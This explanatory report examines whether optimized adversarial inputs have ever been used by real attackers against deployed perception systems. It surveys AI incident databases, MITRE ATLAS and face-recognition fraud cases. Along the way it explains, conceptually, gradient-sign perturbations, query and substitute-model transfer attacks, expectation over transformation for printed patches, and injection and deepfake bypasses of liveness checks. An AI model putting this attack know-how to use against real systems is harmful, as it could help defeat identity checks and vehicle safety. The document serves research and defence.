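# Have adversarial examples been used maliciously against deployed perception systems?

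## What is an optimized adversarial input, and what would confirm an attack with one?

An optimized adversarial input is a picture, object or signal that someone has altered with an algorithm so that a machine-learning model misreads it. Confirming an attack would require public evidence that a hostile actor used such an input against a deployed system. Researchers who have looked for such attackers report little or no evidence of them.

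Airport gates that check faces, cars that brake for pedestrians and drones that pick out vehicles rely on models trained on example images. Researchers have known for more than a decade that small, deliberate changes to an image can cause such a model to make mistakes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered for this purpose. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, classifies this as "evasion", in which the attacker changes only the input and leaves the trained model alone. An adversarial example is optimized if an algorithm chose the change, rather than a person guessing what would work. Most of the research literature studies this kind.

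Few studies have looked for real attackers. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, reviewed supposed real-world attacks on models of all sorts and wrote of "limited evidence". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, a group from universities and industry, could not identify any attacker who computes gradients (lists of numbers that describe how a model's output changes when each part of the input changes slightly). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for software that monitors computer networks for break-ins. The last two papers both rely on Apruzzese and colleagues, so they add little independent evidence, and neither is about cameras.

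### From picture to score

A detector is a model that reports whether a picture contains a certain object, such as a truck. It reads the picture as a list of brightness values, multiplies each by a weight (a number learned in training) and adds up the products. It then repeats much the same arithmetic until it has one score for the object. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector reports a truck. Face recognition also produces a score, which measures how closely the face at the camera resembles a face on file. An attacker tries to lower the score to hide, or raise it to pass for somebody else.

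A toy detector with four brightness values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), illustrates how an optimized adversarial input works. The detector multiplies the values by the weights 2, −1, 3 and −2, adds the results and a constant of −1, and reports an object when this score is above zero. For the values 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 1.8 − 0.8 − 1 = 0.8, so the detector reports an object.

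| Change to the input | New values | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8 | Detected |
| 0.15 against the sign of each weight | 0.45, 0.55, 0.45, 0.55 | −0.4 | Missed |
| 0.15 in stripes (−, −, +, +) | 0.45, 0.25, 0.75, 0.55 | 0.8 | Detected |
| Everything black | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1 | Missed |

Moving each value by 0.15 against the sign of its weight makes all four changes lower the score, by a total of 0.15 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 1.2. The stripes also move each value by 0.15, but two of the changes raise the score by a total of 0.6 and the other two lower it by the same amount, leaving it unchanged. Only two of the sixteen ways to move the four values up or down by 0.15 produce a miss.

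Guessing works much less well as the number of values grows. A colour picture of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 values. If all the weights were the same size, a change that followed their signs would move the score roughly 500 times as far as a typical random change of the same strength (the ratio is the square root of the number of values). The contrast also holds for real networks, which are not simple sums. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) note that classifiers misread adversarial pictures far more often than pictures with random noise, even when the noise is much stronger.

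The attack in the last row of the table requires no knowledge of the detector's weights. Someone blacks out the object, changing some values by four times as much as the optimized attack did, and the toy detector misses it. Large hand-made changes can similarly fool real detectors by making the object unlike anything in their training data, or "out of distribution". A detector trained on ordinary trucks may fail on one covered in netting or odd paint, which is one possible explanation for the patterns that Russian crews have painted on trucks in Ukraine.

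### Three routes to an optimized input

The attacker in the table knew the weights. MITRE D3FEND's *White-Box Optimization* gives the standard definition of this route: the adversary has full access to the model and optimizes the input on it directly. (MITRE is an American non-profit research organization. D3FEND is its catalogue of defences, and it reproduces definitions from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI.) In the toy detector the gradient is simply the list of weights. In a deep network it differs from picture to picture, but anyone who holds the model can compute it with backpropagation, the same procedure that trains the network. Kurakin and colleagues write the simplest attack as

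X_adv = X + ε · sign(∇J)

where X is the picture, ε the size of the change, and J a cost that grows as the model's confidence in the right answer falls. ∇J is the gradient of that cost. The attacker moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the cost, which is the second row of the table in general form. Slower methods repeat the step many times in small amounts, computing the gradient afresh each time.

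An attacker without access to the model's internals can sometimes still learn about it by sending inputs and observing the outputs. Suppose the toy detector returns its score. If raising the first value by 0.01 lifts the score from 0.80 to 0.82, the first weight must be 2. Five queries, one for the unchanged input and one for each value, reveal every weight. The same procedure on the 300-by-300 picture would take about 270,000 queries, and each query reveals much less if the system answers only "yes" or "no". Better search methods need fewer queries. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022), a survey since extended to include work from 2025, describes an attack on face recognition that cut the queries from thousands to dozens by choosing a sticker's position and pattern together. According to MITRE D3FEND's *Black-Box Optimization*, query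 attacks generally work less well than attacks with full access, and the victim may be monitoring the queries.

In the remaining route, the attacker doesn't use the victim's model until the day of the attack. The attacker obtains or trains a substitute, optimizes the input on that, and hopes the input also works on the victim's model. According to MITRE D3FEND's *Black-Box Transfer*, success depends on how close the substitute is to the target, and the toy detector shows why. Suppose the substitute has the right sign for three of the four weights. If the error is on the weight of −1, the resulting change still lowers the real score to −0.1, and the detector misses the object. If the error is on the weight of 3, the score ends at 0.5 and the detector reports the object. A substitute with some errors can therefore still work if it is right where the target is most sensitive.

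### What printing and viewpoint add

All of this assumes that the attacker controls the pixel values that reach the model, but a camera in the street takes its own picture. Until 2016, nobody had established whether adversarial changes would still work after being photographed. Kurakin and colleagues tested this with photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. They used the one-step method above to change the colour values by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They then printed the results on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under normal indoor light, and fed the cropped photographs to the classifier whose gradients they had used.

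On randomly chosen pictures, the classifier correctly labelled 79.8% of the photographed originals and 36.4% of the photographed adversarial versions. Finer adversarial patterns were less likely to survive printing and photographing. With one method, which took many small steps towards the least likely label, the classifier was right on only 1.0% of the altered files, but on 60.0% after they were printed and photographed. The researchers also held prints up to a phone app that ran a different model and saw its labels change, which informally demonstrated that the attack could transfer between models. They chose the software they attacked and worked at a desk, with the camera pointing almost straight at the page.

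Distance, angle and light all change outdoors, and Wei and colleagues list the resulting distortion among the main obstacles to physical attacks. In the toy detector, if a sticker with the successful pattern (−, +, −, +) is one place too far to the right, with the last value wrapping round to the front, every change pushes the score the wrong way. The score rises from 0.8 to 2.0, which makes the object easier to detect.

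The usual solution is to optimize the pattern over many simulated views at once, a method called expectation over transformation. The algorithm renders the current pattern at many random angles, sizes and brightness levels, computes the score for each view, and adjusts the pattern to lower the average score. It repeats this until the pattern works fairly well across the whole range. Some researchers also photograph the real object under varied conditions.

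No pattern of strength 0.15 defeats the toy detector in both the correct and the shifted position. Darkening all four values by 0.4 does, because the score then drops to zero wherever the sticker lands, but a change that large is hard to miss. Size also matters for printed patches. *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* (Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues, Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, 2021) reports that size was a driving factor in whether a patch worked, and that patches optimized for a wide range of rotations became mediocre at all of them. An optimized pattern in the street is therefore likely to be large and visible, though a passer-by may take it for decoration.

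### Five things that are easy to confuse

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which draws on evaluations of deployed systems, points out that adversarial examples are only one of the methods available to an attacker. News reports and even official catalogues tend to group these methods together. For instance, MITRE D3FEND's *Evade AI Model* covers both adversarial data and deepfakes. Determining whether adversarial examples have been used maliciously requires distinguishing five kinds of attack.

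- **Optimized adversarial inputs** come from an algorithm that uses gradients or the answers to repeated queries, by any of the three routes above.
- **Hand-made evasion** comes from guesswork or experience. MITRE D3FEND's *Manual Modification* describes an adversary who alters whatever seems to matter to the model and keeps trying until something works. This shades into the query route. The dividing line is whether a person or an algorithm picks the next attempt.
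- **Presentation attacks** show a false face to a real camera, by means of a photograph, a mask or a screen. The model may do its job perfectly here: it recognizes the face in the photograph, and what fails is the assumption that a living person stands behind it.
- **Injection attacks** bypass the camera and feed false video straight to the software. The Shanghai tax fraud, a favourite example of an "adversarial" attack, belongs here.
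- **Jamming and spoofing** act on the signal. Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise so that the receiver loses it, and spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver or sensor accepts as real. A GPS receiver can fall to either without any machine-learning model being involved.

A single attack can fall into more than one category. Someone who injects video could first optimize its pixels, without having to account for printing or changes in viewpoint. Attacks on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, are the hardest to classify. Wei and colleagues list attacks that fire false laser pulses at a lidar sensor among physical adversarial attacks, but these are also ordinary spoofing. Such an attack counts as optimized only if an algorithm computed the pulses to make the model err.

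### Four conditions for a confirmed case

MITRE already applies a strict rule in ATT&CK, its catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Contribute*, the catalogue takes only behaviour that real adversaries have shown. It leaves out laboratory proofs and techniques known only from red-team exercises, in which testers attack a system with its owner's agreement. The same strictness suits adversarial examples. A confirmed case has to meet four conditions:

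1. **A hostile actor.** Somebody set out to defeat the system for gain, harm or concealment. An indictment or judgment can establish this, and so can an official attribution by a government that names the group responsible.
2. **A system in service.** The model was doing its ordinary work, outside any laboratory or test. The operator's logs or incident report would show it, as would a court record that identifies the system.
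3. **An optimized input.** An algorithm produced the alteration. The best evidence is a seized file or tool: attack code, a substitute model, or a record of automated queries. A recovered object, tested against the model, comes next.
4. **Public evidence of the first three.** Outsiders can read the record and check it. A briefing by an unnamed official does not suffice.

The first condition excludes even the "well-known cases" NIST describes, in which altered images made cars swerve into oncoming lanes, caused stop signs to be misclassified as speed limit signs, and got people in glasses misidentified in high-security settings. NIST names no attacker or victim there, and Wei and colleagues catalogue altered traffic signs and adversarial glasses as research.

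The third condition is the hardest to meet. A seized tool may look ordinary, since MITRE D3FEND's *Adversarial AI Attacks* notes that adversaries may start from existing software libraries. Query logs may contain little evidence because an attacker can test the input on an offline copy of the model, as MITRE D3FEND's *Verify Attack* points out. Investigators may therefore have to test the object itself. They could print the recovered pattern and a few hundred random patterns of the same size and contrast, then compare the model's scores. If the recovered pattern lowers the score far more than any of the others, chance is a poor explanation. A weak result would be less conclusive, because the operator may have updated the model since the attack, or the attacker may have optimized against a substitute that was not close enough. An official attribution without technical detail would not show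 that this condition was met, however sure the government is about who carried out the attack.

MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced three levels of evidence for each technique: "feasible" for research results, "demonstrated" for red-team exercises or realistic demonstrations, and "realized" for use by a threat actor in a real incident. PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that republishes ATLAS data, lists *White-Box Optimization* and *Black-Box Optimization* as "demonstrated" and *Manual Modification* as "realized". The two cases linked to the white-box entry are exercises by the red teams of MITRE and Microsoft. If the site's copy is accurate, MITRE has accepted real incidents in which inputs were altered by hand, but none in which they were optimized using full access to the model or queries.

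None of the four conditions requires the attack to succeed. If a smuggler taped an optimized patch to a van, the case would count even if the border camera flagged the van anyway. Proving that the attack succeeded would also require evidence that the system failed and that it would have worked without the patch. Failure alone is weak evidence of an attack, because these models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. In the 2016 experiment, the classifier got about one in five photographs of the original, unaltered images wrong.

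## What do the public records of AI incidents show?

The main public records of AI incidents include frauds against face recognition, disputes over police surveillance and a good deal of research, but no known case that meets all four conditions. How much that absence means depends on how thorough the records are, and they are compiled in very different ways. Editors run one by hand, security specialists contribute cases to another, and two rely on AI to summarize or sort what people have written elsewhere.

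### What gets into the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, opened around 2020. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or official document, and editors decide whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. Editors look for a specific event that probably would not have happened in the same way without the AI. They also look for at least one source that supports the essentials, but they don't try to settle whether every claim is true.

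This standard requires much less evidence than the four conditions do. An allegation in one newspaper can be enough, and nobody has to seize a tool or test a recovered object. But unlike the four conditions, the editors also require harm or near harm, meaning harm that was avoided only because of something outside the system. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that starts to behave dangerously. It counts as near harm if a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down.

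Suppose the smuggler from the previous section tapes an optimized patch to a van. If the border camera misses the van but a guard happens to stop it, the editors would probably record a near harm. If the camera flags the van despite the patch, they would probably leave the event out, even if police found the attack code on the smuggler's laptop. So the database could be missing confirmed cases in which the attack failed.

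The scope is wide enough to include successful attacks. The guide covers attackers who exploit a weakness in an AI system as well as accidents, and it treats a failed detection as one way a system can contribute to harm. If a newspaper had reported that somebody used an adversarial sticker to crash a car, the editors would have had good reason to list it.

### The 2022 search and later entries

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, who took up the question in July 2022, searched the database for such cases in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023). They found no evidence of a real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved gradient computations, even though an optimized attack on a spam filter or malware detector would also have counted. On whether real attackers compute gradients, they concluded, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

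The database has grown a lot since then. A chart in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) shows slightly over 400 incidents in December 2022. Two years later, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues were working with more than 750 in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Entries for events in January 2026 are numbered as high as 1390. Editors later merged or withdrew some of the numbered entries, but the 2022 search still covered less than a third of what the database now holds.

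Two recent entries on face recognition concern what officials did with a system, and a third concerns an apparent mistake that nobody is said to have provoked. AI Incident Database's *Facial recognition systems* lists a 2025 case in which New Orleans police reportedly received live alerts from a private camera network despite a local ordinance. AI Incident Database's *Facial recognition technology* describes a legal observer near Minneapolis who said that a Border Patrol agent addressed her by name and claimed to have identified her by her face. She reportedly lost her trusted-traveller status three days later. According to the third entry (AI Incident Database, 2026), immigration officers in Oregon scanned one woman twice with the app Mobile Fortify and got two different names, both wrong.

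A few examples can't replace a fresh search of the whole database. That search will require reading the incident descriptions, because the subject tags are unreliable for this purpose. "Facial recognition systems" and "facial recognition technology" are separate tags with separate lists of incidents, and Atherton and McGregor don't require editors who update an old entry to tag the systems involved.

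### Research filed alongside real events

The database contains articles about adversarial attacks on cameras, but a listing there does not prove that an attack caused harm. The database distinguishes reports, which are source documents, from incidents, which are the events that editors construct from them. Editors can also file a report as an "issue", meaning a harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has yet detected.

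The best-known example is IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017). It covers a study in which researchers altered a stop sign so that a classifier labeled it a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign in every test image. They had trained the classifier themselves on only about 4,500 signs, so no car in service was involved. McGregor and colleagues use the article as an example of what is not an incident, because "the vulnerability has yet to be exploited."

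Other reports in the database also involved no hostile actor. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) describes a test on a commercial camera in two Teslas. The "hackers" were researchers at the security company McAfee, who ran the test and disclosed the result to Tesla and the camera's maker. HackRead's *'Optical Adversarial Attack' uses low-cost projector to trick AI* (2021) covers work by researchers at Purdue University.

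The AI Incident Database originally listed one demonstration as Incident 159. Tencent Keen Security Lab, the research arm of a Chinese technology company, had found that crafted inputs could mislead the lane recognition in Tesla's Autopilot. The editors later downgraded the entry because the reports described "a vulnerability with projected harms" and no harm in the real world (AI Incident Database, 2022). The database's old page, *Tesla Autopilot’s Lane Recognition Allegedly Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, is still online. It carries a note about the downgrade, but also a standard line alleging that Tesla's system "harmed Tesla drivers". Anyone who counts the titles containing "adversarial" will include this one.

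Some listed incidents may never have happened. The AI Incident Database's entry *Image Classification of Battle Tanks* describes a model that supposedly learned to tell tanks apart by their surroundings, but calls the story "potentially apocryphal". In 2022 the editors named it as a candidate for removal from the incident list.

### Trackers that rely on AI

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents and hazards and uses AI to write the summaries. It warns that the entries do not represent its official views. One entry, *Android Facial Recognition Flaw Allows Unauthorized Access via Photos* (2026), reports that the British consumer group Which? found that a printed photo could unlock 64% of the Android phones it had tested since 2022. This was a presentation attack carried out by testers, not criminals, and the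 photos were not optimized to fool the system.

A tracker from MIT charts AI incidents by type, severity and year. A language model produces its classifications from the AI Incident Database's reports, so the tracker can't include an attack that is missing from the database. Both also rely on public reporting, which Our World in Data expects to cause an undercount, particularly in regions with less media coverage.

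### Incidents and exercises in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE's ATLAS is more useful here because it separates real attacks from tests, labelling each case study an "incident" or an "exercise". An exercise is an attack that researchers or a red team carried out to see whether it would work. An incident happened outside such a test. ATLAS lists both kinds together, so the total is a poor measure of how often real attacks on AI systems happen. It had 33 case studies in September 2025. EC-Council, which trains and certifies security professionals, gives a figure of 57 and calls them all "real-world", which blurs the distinction between incidents and exercises.

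At least three of the case studies concern face recognition, and they fail the four conditions for different reasons.

Of the three, only the record of the Shanghai tax fraud describes an actual crime. According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the record, the attackers used a virtual camera app to feed a generated video to the identity check. The case therefore meets the conditions of a hostile actor and a deployed system. But the video was generated to look like the victim, and the record lists no step in which an algorithm tuned it against the model, so the record doesn't show that it was an adversarial example.

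PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* is probably the closest of the three to adversarial examples in technique. It was a physical attack on a commercial service, using methods from the adversarial research literature. But the attackers were MITRE's own red team, so it is labeled "exercise".

In the remaining case, also at PromptRiskDB, researchers passed a mobile identity check by streaming a deepfake into it. According to the record, they "could then have caused financial harm", which means they didn't. The case lacks a hostile actor, and again none of the steps described involves optimization against the model.

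MITRE's older claims about real use look weaker after a review of the cases behind them. Its early *Case Studies Page* lists eleven attacks on machine learning as evidence that such attacks are "being seen in-the-wild". For face recognition, the list includes the Shanghai fraud and MITRE's own test. Another entry names Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, but its title describes a misconfiguration. The claim may well hold for machine learning in general, but the list contains no evidence that criminals had used adversarial examples against cameras.

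The most direct claim of real use in any of these records is in a later ATLAS case. According to the PromptRiskDB record, dated December 2022, "adversarial examples were identified in the logs" of a commercial detector of phishing sites, which are fake web pages built to steal passwords. The claim very probably goes back to Apruzzese and colleagues, who had obtained data from such a detector that year. They found that most of the suspicious pages were out of distribution, and that a small subset of the others used tricks known for decades. The attackers and the system were real, but these findings give no sign of optimization, and the detector analyzed web pages rather than camera input. In this record, "adversarial example" seems to mean any input that a hostile person has made hard to classify.

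### What the maturity labels add

ATLAS's technique labels support the same conclusion when read at the level of specific methods. In copies of the data from spring 2026, all three methods of producing an optimized input are labeled "demonstrated" (shown in tests), while manual modification is labeled "realized" (used by real attackers).

All four belong to a broader technique that insidejob's *Craft Adversarial Data*, on another site that copies ATLAS, also labels "realized". Attackers have, in a loose sense, used adversarial data in real attacks on AI, but the label can rest on hand-made changes alone or on systems that have nothing to do with images. For example, one of the incidents that PromptRiskDB lists under the same heading began when McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family.

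These copies are probably accurate, though a copying error is possible. MITRE publishes the labels in its own data file, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that sorts techniques by maturity on the ATLAS website. MITRE's other site, D3FEND, gives the definitions without labels, so it can't be used to check the copies. But both third-party sites give manual modification the same label, and the exercises attached to the white-box entry fit "demonstrated".

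A more serious limit is that "demonstrated" reflects what people have brought to MITRE. Cunningham and Dotter thank sixteen organizations for contributing to the latest phase of work. Five are banks, many of the others sell security or computing services, and none is a carmaker. The same phase produced more than 20 new case studies, with an emphasis on language models and AI agents (systems that act with little human oversight). The growth in the total is therefore weak evidence that people have searched more thoroughly for attacks on cameras. However, MITRE now updates the catalogue every month, so it could add a well-documented case quickly.

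### Official assessments

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI describes "well-known cases" of swerving cars and misread stop signs, which became well known through research. Both descriptions closely match research that the AI Incident Database files as issues. The stop sign matches the 2017 study, and the swerving car matches the work of Tencent Keen Security Lab, which used stickers on the road, as the press reported at the time. The taxonomy is the clearest example of how government overviews sometimes make adversarial examples sound like they are already a practical problem on the roads.

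*Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), from AISI Japan, the government's AI safety institute, says that attacks exploiting the characteristics of AI systems are "increasingly reported". Its stated sources include academic papers, so the increase may partly be in publications. It also warns that abnormal outputs in automated driving can cause traffic accidents, which does not mean that an attacker has caused one.

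More than 100 experts helped to prepare the International AI Safety Report 2026. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* explains that the report deals with general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. A camera model that only finds pedestrians, or a gate that only compares faces, largely falls outside that scope, so readers could conclude very little if the report did not mention adversarial patches.

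The table compares the records. The last column counts only optimized inputs that a hostile actor used against a deployed perception system.

| Record | Period | How cases get in | Perception cases | Hostile use of an optimized input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | About 2020 to 2026 | Public submissions, which editors review | Surveillance disputes and misidentifications, among others; research on signs and lanes filed as reports or issues | None in the 2022 search, which covered less than a third of today's entries |
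| OECD monitor | Ongoing; phone entry from April 2026 | News coverage, with AI-written summaries | Includes a consumer test of phones with printed photos | None in the phone test |
| MIT tracker | Same as the AI Incident Database | A language model classifies that database's reports | No independent cases | No independent evidence |
| MITRE ATLAS | Updates from June 2021 to May 2026 | Contributions from companies, researchers and other users | At least three on face recognition: one fraud and two tests | None known; optimization techniques labelled "demonstrated" |
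| NIST taxonomy | 2025 edition | Review of the literature | "Well-known cases" that match published research | None identified |

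## How have criminals defeated face recognition?

Criminals have usually defeated face recognition by giving it a photo or video of the person they wanted to impersonate. Authorities in China, Brazil, India and Spain have described such frauds. Researchers have used optimized patterns to fool recognizers, including one in a commercial service, but no known criminal case involves such a pattern.

Remote identity checks usually combine a recognizer, which compares faces, with a liveness check. The liveness check, often a separate model, looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera, such as a blink or a turn of the head. Many services also check whether the customer's ID document is genuine. The recognizer correctly matches a picture of the victim, so the main obstacle for a fraudster who shows one is the liveness check.

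### The Shanghai tax fraud

Businesses in China record payments on official invoices, which the State Taxation Administration issues partly to limit tax evasion. A false invoice lets the buyer claim an expense it never had. According to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, two people surnamed Wu and Zhou had been issuing false invoices through a shell company since 2018. To do so, they had to pass a face check on a government-run platform. The newspaper relies on a report in the Xinhua Daily Telegraph and a notice from prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou District, who announced the prosecution in January 2021.

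The group bought high-definition photographs and personal details on an online black market. They used an app to turn the photographs into videos in which the faces appeared to nod, blink and open their mouths, then sent the videos to the platform from a specially prepared phone. One suspect explained that during the check "the mobile camera would not start", and the platform received the video instead. This account is the best evidence that the group used an injection attack, since it describes the video replacing the camera's input to the model.

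*虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (Yuan, 2021), a Shanghai newspaper article, almost certainly describes the same case, because the prosecutors' office and the method match. The face-recognition offence came to light during a very large case about false value-added tax invoices. The people who made the videos had also helped others get into apps for government services, security, payments and everyday purchases. The authorities held them criminally liable for infringing citizens' personal information. In Yuan's account, the video makers seem to have supplied a service to the invoice sellers, whereas MITRE's case record attributes the whole scheme to two individuals.

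The accounts also differ on what the sum represents. According to MITRE's record, the two "were able to fraudulently collect $77 million". The South China Morning Post reports almost the same figure, 500 million yuan or $76.2 million, as the value of the invoices. Buyers of false invoices normally pay a fee much smaller than the amount printed on them. At a hypothetical fee of 5%, the group would have collected 25 million yuan, or less than $4 million. The tax authority's loss would be different again, since it depends on what the buyers did with the invoices.

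A fact sheet from MITRE (2023) goes further and describes "losses of over $77 million through an adversarial attack". Both the loss figure and the term "adversarial attack" are doubtful. The prosecutors' statements add public evidence that a hostile actor attacked a system in service, but the case still doesn't meet the condition of an optimized input, because neither the prosecutors' account nor the steps that PromptRiskDB copies from MITRE include a pattern tuned to the recognizer. The group had little reason to want one, because the recognizer was comparing two images of the victim's own face.

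AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, nevertheless lists the case under "Adversarial Example". The entry is not an independent assessment, since it repeats MITRE's description almost word for word and is labeled an "ATLAS Case Study".

### Later injection attacks

More recent frauds have relied on face-swapping, in which software puts the victim's face on someone else's moving head. The OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) describes a man in Nanjing who bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used face-swap software to get into accounts on a financial platform. Despite having so much data, he reached only 23 accounts and took 15,996 yuan. A court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison.

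*Personal data breach made criminal offense* (Cao, 2025) describes a similar case that China's top court published in June 2025. In 2021, a man surnamed Xu bought images of about 130 faces and software for getting past face recognition. He unlocked gaming accounts and rented the software out. Another man, surnamed Li, used it to help people back into blocked social media accounts. They received prison sentences of nine and six months.

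Cao writes that Li exploited "loopholes in facial recognition software", which could describe anything from injected video to an optimized input. The offence was infringing personal information, as in Shanghai. To convict on that charge, a court must establish that the defendants traded in other people's faces, but it may not need to explain how the software worked. A conviction is therefore good evidence of a hostile actor, but it may not show which technique was used.

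In Brazil, federal police launched Operation Face Off in May 2025 against a group that had taken over accounts on gov.br, the government's login for public services. The suspects had simulated other people's facial features to pass the login's face check, according to the company blog Brownpipe. Police served five temporary arrest warrants and 16 search warrants. The OECD's *Brazilian Police Dismantle AI-Driven Deepfake Fraud Ring* (2026) describes another group, which used generated faces to pass a telecom company's checks. The group took over victims' phone lines and then got into their financial accounts.

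The Spanish case is more recent. Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (August 2026) reported the arrest of a man in Murcia. Police accuse him of trying to obtain digital signatures in other people's names, which he could have used for financial fraud. He allegedly appeared in a certificate provider's video calls with a forged ID card while software changed his face to match the photo on it. He also arranged coloured lights to imitate the card's security features. Police count 38 attempts involving more than 30 people but haven't said how many succeeded. The scheme was exposed when the false face glitched during a call and showed his own.

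It isn't clear whether a model, an employee or both compared the face with the card. If only an employee did, there was no recognizer to fool, so the case would also fail the condition that the target be a deployed perception system. Either way, the lights are a good example of hand-made evasion, because they made a forged card look real and someone could have found the right arrangement by trial and error.

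A fraudster may also be able to avoid the face check altogether. Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong found security flaws in 11 of the 18 mobile face-recognition kits they studied (CUHK, 2023). App makers build such kits into their products, so an ordinary software flaw in one kit could affect many apps, even if the kit recognizes faces accurately.

### Screens, photographs, wigs and blended passports

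Presentation attacks need even less equipment, because the real camera stays in use. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested four people accused of using commercial AI services to turn victims' photographs into videos of them blinking. According to NDTV's *Gemini To Meta*, the group showed the videos on screens during official identity checks. This let them change the phone numbers attached to victims' Aadhaar profiles, the records linked to India's national identity numbers. One-time passwords then went to the group's phones, and its members opened bank accounts and applied for loans.

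A Brazilian suspect allegedly fooled a bank's face check by attaching large cutouts of victims' photographs to a dummy, then applied for loans, according to Finextra's *Cops arrest man for taping photos to a dummy*. Police in Barueri confiscated a pile of the photographs. If the allegation is right, at least one bank's app accepted a flat paper photograph as a live customer.

Between October 2020 and December 2021, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California after getting past ID.me, a company that verifies identities for the state. According to MITRE's record, he obtained fake driving licences that combined stolen personal details with photographs of himself in wigs, then wore the same wig for the selfie. The face recognizer seems to have worked correctly, since both faces were his, but the check on the licence failed. He received at least $3.4 million. In May 2023 a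 court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

In a morphing attack, software blends photographs of two people into one. One of them applies for a passport with the blended photo, and the other travels on it. A recognizer typically turns each face into a long list of numbers and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Suppose the lists had only two numbers, with (1, 0) for the applicant and (0, 1) for the traveler, who would score 0 against each other. A perfect blend would be (0.71, 0.71), which scores 0.71 against either of them, so an airport gate with a threshold of 0.6 would let both through.

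Criminals appear to have used this method. Matjaž Torkar of the Slovenian police gave a talk on morphing cases in Slovenia at a 2022 NIST conference. But ordinary morphing software only averages the two faces, without using a recognizer. If a forger used an algorithm to find the blend that scored highest against both people on a substitute recognizer, the resulting passport photo would be an optimized input.

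### Vendors' counts

Companies that sell fraud protection report far more attacks than police do. Group-IB, a cybersecurity firm based in Singapore, says it recorded 8,065 injection attempts against one financial institution between January and August 2025, all using AI-generated deepfakes. *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud*, the Biometric Update article that reports the figure, doesn't name the institution, so outsiders can't check the count. One persistent fraudster could also account for a large share of the attempts.

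A report by two other companies, Liminal and Unico, gives the same number and adds $347 million in "verified losses". Biometric Update's *Global fraud escalation drives new wave of biometric and continuous verification* repeats both figures. If every attempt succeeded, the average loss would be about $43,000, and if some failed, the average per successful attempt would be higher. That seems high for loan applications at a single institution, so the loss figure may cover more than these attempts.

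Liminal and Unico also divide cases by method, classifying 30.9% as physical presentation attacks, 45.8% as simple injection, and 23.3% as advanced deepfakes or manipulated monitors. They have no category for optimized inputs. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a company without a category for them would presumably count them as something else.

Interpol's 2026 assessment of cybercrime in Africa also describes criminals using AI to bypass biometric checks, according to Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification*. Unlike the vendors, Interpol has no product to sell, so the general trend is easier to believe than any one vendor's count.

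### What researchers have done with optimized patterns

An optimized pattern can make a recognizer confuse two people who look nothing alike, which none of these frauds required. In the best-known demonstration, *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed optimized colourful patterns and attached them to spectacle frames. One man wearing such frames passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of the images, while another passed as the actor Clive Owen in only about 16%. The researchers had full access to the recognizers in these tests and took the pictures indoors.

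MITRE's exercise, which its record dates to 2020, was closer to a real attack because the target was a commercial face identification service. The red team could send pictures to the service through an ordinary account, but the steps in MITRE's record don't include access to the model's internals. The team first queried the service to find out which people it could identify. It then collected public data, trained a substitute model on it, and optimized a patch on the substitute using expectation over transformation, which averages over many simulated views. When the team printed the patch and placed it in front of the camera, the service misidentified people in the way the team had chosen.

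This attack followed the transfer route from start to finish, and it shows that an attacker doesn't need full access to the victim's model. However, MITRE gives no success rate, so the patch may have worked nearly every time or only once. The service also differed from most of the systems in the criminal cases, because it compared a face with many people on file and returned a name. A bank's app usually compares the customer with one stored face and returns yes or no, which gives an attacker less information to use.

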